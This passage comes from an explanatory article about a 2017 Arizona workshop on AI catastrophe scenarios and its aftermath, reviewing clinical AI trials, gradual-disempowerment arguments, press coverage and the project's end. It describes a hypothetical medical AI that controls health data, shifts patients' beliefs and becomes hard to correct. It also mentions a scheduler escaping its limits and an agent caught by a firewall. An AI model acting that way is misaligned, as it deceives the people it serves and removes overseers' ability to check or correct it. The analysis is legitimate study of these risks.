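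One could reasonably ask why this scenario counts as an adverse outcome. Patients have always followed advice they could not check, and public health campaigns already nudge people towards healthier habits. People in the story can still refuse the system, although those who do are usually in much worse health. If people went back to human doctors, more of them would die, including infants. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go, and who believes the figures, should probably call the outcome good.

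The figures showing that people are better off are weak evidence, because they come largely from AI-consult, the system whose effects are in question. In 2050 there are fewer cases of mental and physical disability than one would expect, and hardly anyone can find out why, because AI-consult controls the health data. It may have prevented the disabilities, stopped recording them, or steered parents away from having certain children. People's reports of happiness are also less informative once the system can change what they believe. A mistake in the system's goals would be difficult to correct, since obstructing its access to data is illegal. These objections hold even for someone who places no value on self-government, and anyone who does value it has a further objection that would remain even if health had improved.

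Some evidence from chatbots supports the doubt about satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users rated conversations with Anthropic's model Claude above average when the conversations had a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were also above average when a conversation had actually distorted the user's picture of reality, but well below average when it had distorted their value judgements or actions. So people do sometimes notice and object, although users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. A system that learned from such ratings could drift, without anyone intending it, towards the kind of influence AI-consult has in 2040.

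The story's early steps are easier to compare with evidence, because doctors now use similar tools. One of them is also named AI Consult, by coincidence. It runs on an OpenAI model at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It checks a clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to read a red warning before they continue, but they make the final decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients did not clearly benefit. In the group with the tool, 3.8% later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of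 the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

A randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics had similar results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. These results fall far short of the packet's scenario, in which overwhelming benefits silence every critic.

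The same trial does show where pressure on doctors could come from. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6%. In the packet, evidence of avoidable errors by doctors leads to compulsory laws. The tool also cost only about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

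Results elsewhere depend on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. In a trial that used written cases, however, GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic scores, which were 76% with it and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its lead over the doctors may not carry over to real patients, because a written case already contains the relevant facts, which a doctor normally has to draw out of a patient. If it did carry over, it would be an argument for letting the machine overrule the doctor, as happens in the story.

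If doctors lose their skills, society will find it harder to stop using such systems. The best-known warning comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the study, which covered 1,443 procedures done without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. However, the two groups of patients differed, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

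A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from where they started. This trial probably deserves more weight because it was planned in advance and compared each doctor with their own earlier results. But some of the inexperienced doctors did only a few procedures in the last phase, and each doctor used the AI for a few hundred procedures at most. Neither study tests what happens to a profession after twenty years of reliance.

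In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern from medicine to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that incremental adoption of AI could erode human influence over all three and end in existential catastrophe, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system. As AI replaces human work and thought, votes and consumer choices would have less effect. The packet's scenario is less dark, because AI-consult continues to make people healthier after it loses its human supervisors.

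A reply on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts the paper's argument that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint will disappear if AI makes human labour obsolete. In the packet, insurers back AI-consult because healthy customers save them money. The story doesn't cover what would happen to AI-consult's goals if the institutions that pay for it no longer gained from human health.

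Others in the online debate objected that people with honest and capable AI advisers could ask whether they were losing control, and would be warned in time. This is a serious objection to the paper, but asking would not help the patients of 2040, whose adviser is already changing their beliefs. Even an honest adviser might recommend government reforms that its makers do not allow it to help with.

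*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism of gradual scenarios, which is that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. AI-consult depends on the same assumption. Doctors, insurers and campaigners all resist it and fail within a few paragraphs, although medicine is a heavily regulated profession with a long record of defending its authority. In 2025, clinicians at Penda were still free to ignore the tool's advice, and often did, even though it was usually sound.

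## Press coverage, stated conclusions and what followed

Outsiders first heard about the scenarios from Bloomberg on 2 March 2017, four days after the workshop ended. Dina Bass's article, which one blog copied under the title *What could possibly go wrong?* (2017), is still the only detailed account by a journalist. It covered markets, war, elections and cyberattack, but left out the runaway scheduler and AI-consult, the two scenarios in which people lose control of AI without any attacker. The omission is odd because the article opens with the fear of an "evil race of robot overlords". Someone who knew the workshop only from Bloomberg would have thought it was entirely about people misusing AI.

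### The doomsday label

The organisers wrote to participants about "adverse outcomes", which could describe both a rigged stock market and a world war. Bass used "doomsday" instead. That word suited Krauss's connection with the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, but it described some of the scenarios poorly. In the packet's section on markets, for example, the milder result of manipulation is that markets work less efficiently.

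Bloomberg's headline mentioned solutions in brackets. TechCentral cut them, leaving "Scientists gather to plot AI doomsday scenarios". New Equipment Digest kept Bloomberg's headline and added a subheading that compared the exercise to a "futuristic game of cops and robbers" to keep the clock from reaching midnight. The NZ Herald ran a shortened version. Michael Wellman's own university, the University of Michigan, also used the word "doomsday". Its page *AI* (2017), from 4 March, called the event an "AI doomsday workshop". Another of its notices called it an "AI doomsday prevention workshop", which better reflected the blue teams' work.

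Two outlets rewrote the story and introduced mistakes. Futurism reported that the participants split into two teams and that the red team had the job of imagining the catastrophes. In fact the organisers had settled the scenarios and the teams before anyone arrived, and some people changed sides between topics. Because the teams argued about disasters that the organisers had given them, the exercise doesn't show that the participants thought those disasters were worth worrying about.

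Futurism also took the lack of good answers to some scenarios as a sign of "just how unprepared we are at present". The evidence for this was thin. John Launchbury and Kathleen Fisher had described one session on cyberattack in which the red team thought attackers could hide their activity, for instance by getting innocent people to play an addictive video game, but nobody had tried this.

The other rewrite, RT's *'Who's in control?' Scientists gather to discuss AI doomsday scenarios*, treated the closed workshop and the Great Debate, the public event on the Saturday evening, as a single event. It gave that event the debate's title and described the "doomsday games" as part of it. It also presented two remarks by Krauss as if he had made them together, though one came from the university's announcement before the debate and the other from the interview with Bloomberg afterwards. RT added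 Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI and a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, neither of which came from the workshop.

Bass reported that Horvitz had cited research on making a self-driving car misread a stop sign as a yield sign. Retellings by Futurism, RT and the University of Michigan turned this into one of the workshop's scenarios. Participants may well have discussed it, since the ASU Origins Project packet lists "Manipulation & Disruption of AI Systems" as a secondary subject under cybersecurity, but the session's main subject was attacks by AI on other systems.

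All these versions depend on Bass, though RT's also draws on the university's publicity. Their agreement is therefore not additional evidence of what happened at the workshop.

### The Great Debate

The debate took place at 7 p.m. on 25 February in the Gammage Auditorium on the Tempe campus, under the title "The Future of Artificial Intelligence – Who's in Control?" Tickets cost $12 to $45, and ASU students could get two for free, according to ASU Now. Krauss shared the stage with Horvitz, Tallinn, Fisher and Subbarao Kambhampati, all of whom also took part in the closed sessions.

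The announcement gave no motion or opposing sides, so "debate" may be too strong a word. It mentioned that "some futurists" feared a "rise of machines over humanity". Krauss said the purpose was "not to generate fear of the future" and that AI could greatly benefit humanity, but that it made sense to look realistically at where the technology might go.

The title focused on control, but most of the closed programme concerned conflict and misuse. RT's merger is therefore misleading, because a reader would reasonably conclude that forty experts had spent the weekend discussing whether machines would take over. Only two of the six sessions came close to that question.

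### What people took away from it

The workshop produced no known joint statement. The closest thing to a list of conclusions is one sentence in the notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre, which mentioned "numerous actionable take-home messages" and gave two examples: more work on the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity, and possible new regulation in particular fields "such as automated finance and healthcare".

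CSER did not explain the first point, but the scenarios suggest what it could mean. A more capable scheduler might escape its limits with tricks that hackers already use. The packet's cyberweapon is built to survive, and AI safety researchers study how to switch off such programs. ROME, the agent that a firewall caught, is a later example of this overlap between AI safety and computer security.

The second point is harder to act on because CSER named no rule or regulator. Finance and health care naturally came up, since two scenarios were set in them. More regulation also might not help with AI-consult, because legislators and judges in that scenario side with the system. A useful rule would have to protect people's ability to check and overrule the system, and it is unclear whether anyone proposed one.

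These were also one institute's impressions. Its two session chairs were well placed to hear what others thought, but participants from DARPA or Microsoft might have drawn up different lists. The notice contains no claim that the participants agreed on anything.

Bass reported that the organisers wanted the workshop to start conversations, raise awareness and combine ideas from different disciplines. Any good workshop does these things to some extent, so it would be hard to show that this one had failed.

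Launchbury hoped that the presence of policy figures would lead to agreements on rules for cyberwar, automated weapons and robot troops. This looks optimistic, since the guest list included no diplomats and nobody from Russia or China, whose consent such rules would need. The participants could have carried ideas back to their governments, but the workshop is not credited in any known agreement.

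Krauss told Bass that some of what he had seen "informed" his thinking on whether the Doomsday Clock should move closer to midnight. He chaired the Bulletin's board of sponsors, which the Science and Security Board consults when it sets the clock. The clock stood at two and a half minutes to midnight at the time and moved to two minutes in January 2018, when the Bulletin's greatest concern was nuclear weapons. Krauss may have mentioned the workshop in those discussions, but there is no sign that it affected the decision. He was not entirely pessimistic, and told Bloomberg that some apparent cataclysms might do no harm.

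### The promised materials

Krauss also told Bass that the Origins Project planned to publish materials from the closed sessions and might hold further workshops on one or two of the scenarios. The plan to publish was believable because in 2015 the project had opened a free online archive, the Origins Education Portal, for material from its private workshops. According to the ASU Origins Project newsletter, the first collection drew on an April 2014 workshop on violence led by the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the second offered videos from a February 2015 workshop on extinctions.

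No AI collection or follow-up workshop on any of the six scenarios is known. Later in 2017, the ASU Origins Project home page had pictures of the Great Debate and a link to a question-and-answer article with its panellists, but nothing from the closed sessions. It still described the violence collection as "only the beginning" and listed two upcoming events, a trip to Machu Picchu and an Amazon cruise.

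The most likely explanation is a backlog. The newsletter, published before the AI workshop, still listed material from the March 2016 workshop on pattern processing as forthcoming. Material from the AI sessions would have had to wait behind it, and the project closed in 2018. The organisers may also have had second thoughts about publishing ideas for making cyberattacks harder to stop, although none of them is known to have said so.

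### The Oxford workshop and the malicious-use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a better-known report published a year after the workshop, surveyed how criminals, states and others might use AI to cause harm. It is not the workshop's missing proceedings, but four of its 26 authors were on the participant list in Arizona: Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Dario Amodei.

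The report came from a different meeting, however. On 19 and 20 February 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford hosted a workshop on "bad actors" and AI, which Brundage and Avin co-chaired. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a joint organiser, wrote that the guests included experts in cybersecurity, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, and that they considered automated hacking, targeted propaganda and autonomous weapons. In its update for early 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) announced that this workshop would lead to a report, and separately mentioned that Brundage had taken part in the Arizona exercise.

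In their introduction, Brundage and colleagues describe the report as a summary of the Oxford workshop's findings and their own conclusions from later research, and do not mention the Arizona workshop. Arizona State University appears on the title page only as an affiliation of Brundage and another author, Heather Roff. CSER's website lists the report as a related resource beside its notices on both workshops, but this does not prove a connection either.

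The subjects overlap most on hacking and propaganda. Brundage and colleagues warned that AI could remove the usual trade-off between the scale of a cyberattack and its effectiveness. Spear phishing, for example, takes a lot of human work because the attacker writes a deceptive message for one particular person, but a machine could do this for many targets at once. They also discussed imitated voices and faked videos, much as the packet had.

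But the report leaves out much of what the Arizona participants discussed. It covers only deliberate harm, which rules out the runaway scheduler and AI-consult. It also leaves out conflicts that get out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster, although it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent". That excludes the version of the war scenario in which an accidental false alarm starts the fighting. The report considers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, whereas the scenarios in the Arizona homework had to be at least five years away.

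The Arizona workshop may still have influenced the report. One of the report's main recommendations was that AI researchers should borrow good practices from computer security, and its suggestions for research included red teaming and the responsible disclosure of flaws in AI systems. This resembles CSER's first lesson from Arizona, but the cybersecurity experts at the Oxford workshop could easily have prompted the same idea. The Oxford workshop could also have influenced the Arizona one. It ended on the day the Arizona organisers sent out their packet, and Brundage and Avin, who had been at Oxford, were due in Tempe four days later.

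### The end of the project and the release of the papers

In early August 2018, Krauss announced that the university had not renewed his five-year appointment as director of the Origins Project, which had expired in July. The decision followed allegations of sexual misconduct against him, first reported by BuzzFeed, and the university's finding that he had broken its policy. The State Press (2018) reported that Lindy Elkins-Tanton, a planetary scientist who directed ASU's School of Earth and Space Exploration, would take over, so the project did not seem certain to close at that point.

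By late September the Origins Project was no longer a separate project. In ASU Now's *Origins Project will be transitioned into ASU's Interplanetary Initiative* (2018), the university presented the change as a way to use the staff's skills in events and public communication, and promised a series of events on space. It did not mention AI or the portal. Krauss wrote on Twitter that the project "ended yesterday", according to The State Press. The project's Twitter page disappeared soon afterwards.

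Krauss, who has denied the allegations, retired from the university in 2019. The encyclopedia article *Lawrence Krauss* lists him as principal officer of the Origins Project Foundation as of 2022. This organisation, founded in 2019, is separate from the university programme that held the workshop.

The workshop's planning papers eventually became public through the official releases of Jeffrey Epstein's files. Epstein had given the Origins Project $250,000, according to *Epstein used his ties to Nobel laureate scientists to try to rebuild his image* (Neuman and Berger, 2026). Krauss forwarded him the organisers' email and its attachments less than two hours after it went out. The forwarded copy from Krauss and Huggins is dated 21 February 2017 in Greenwich time, and Krauss's only comment was "fyi..". The released ASU Origins Project participant list has a revision date of 24 February, so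 it is probably a later version than the one attached to that email, and it is unclear how it reached the files. There is no known evidence that Epstein funded or attended the workshop.
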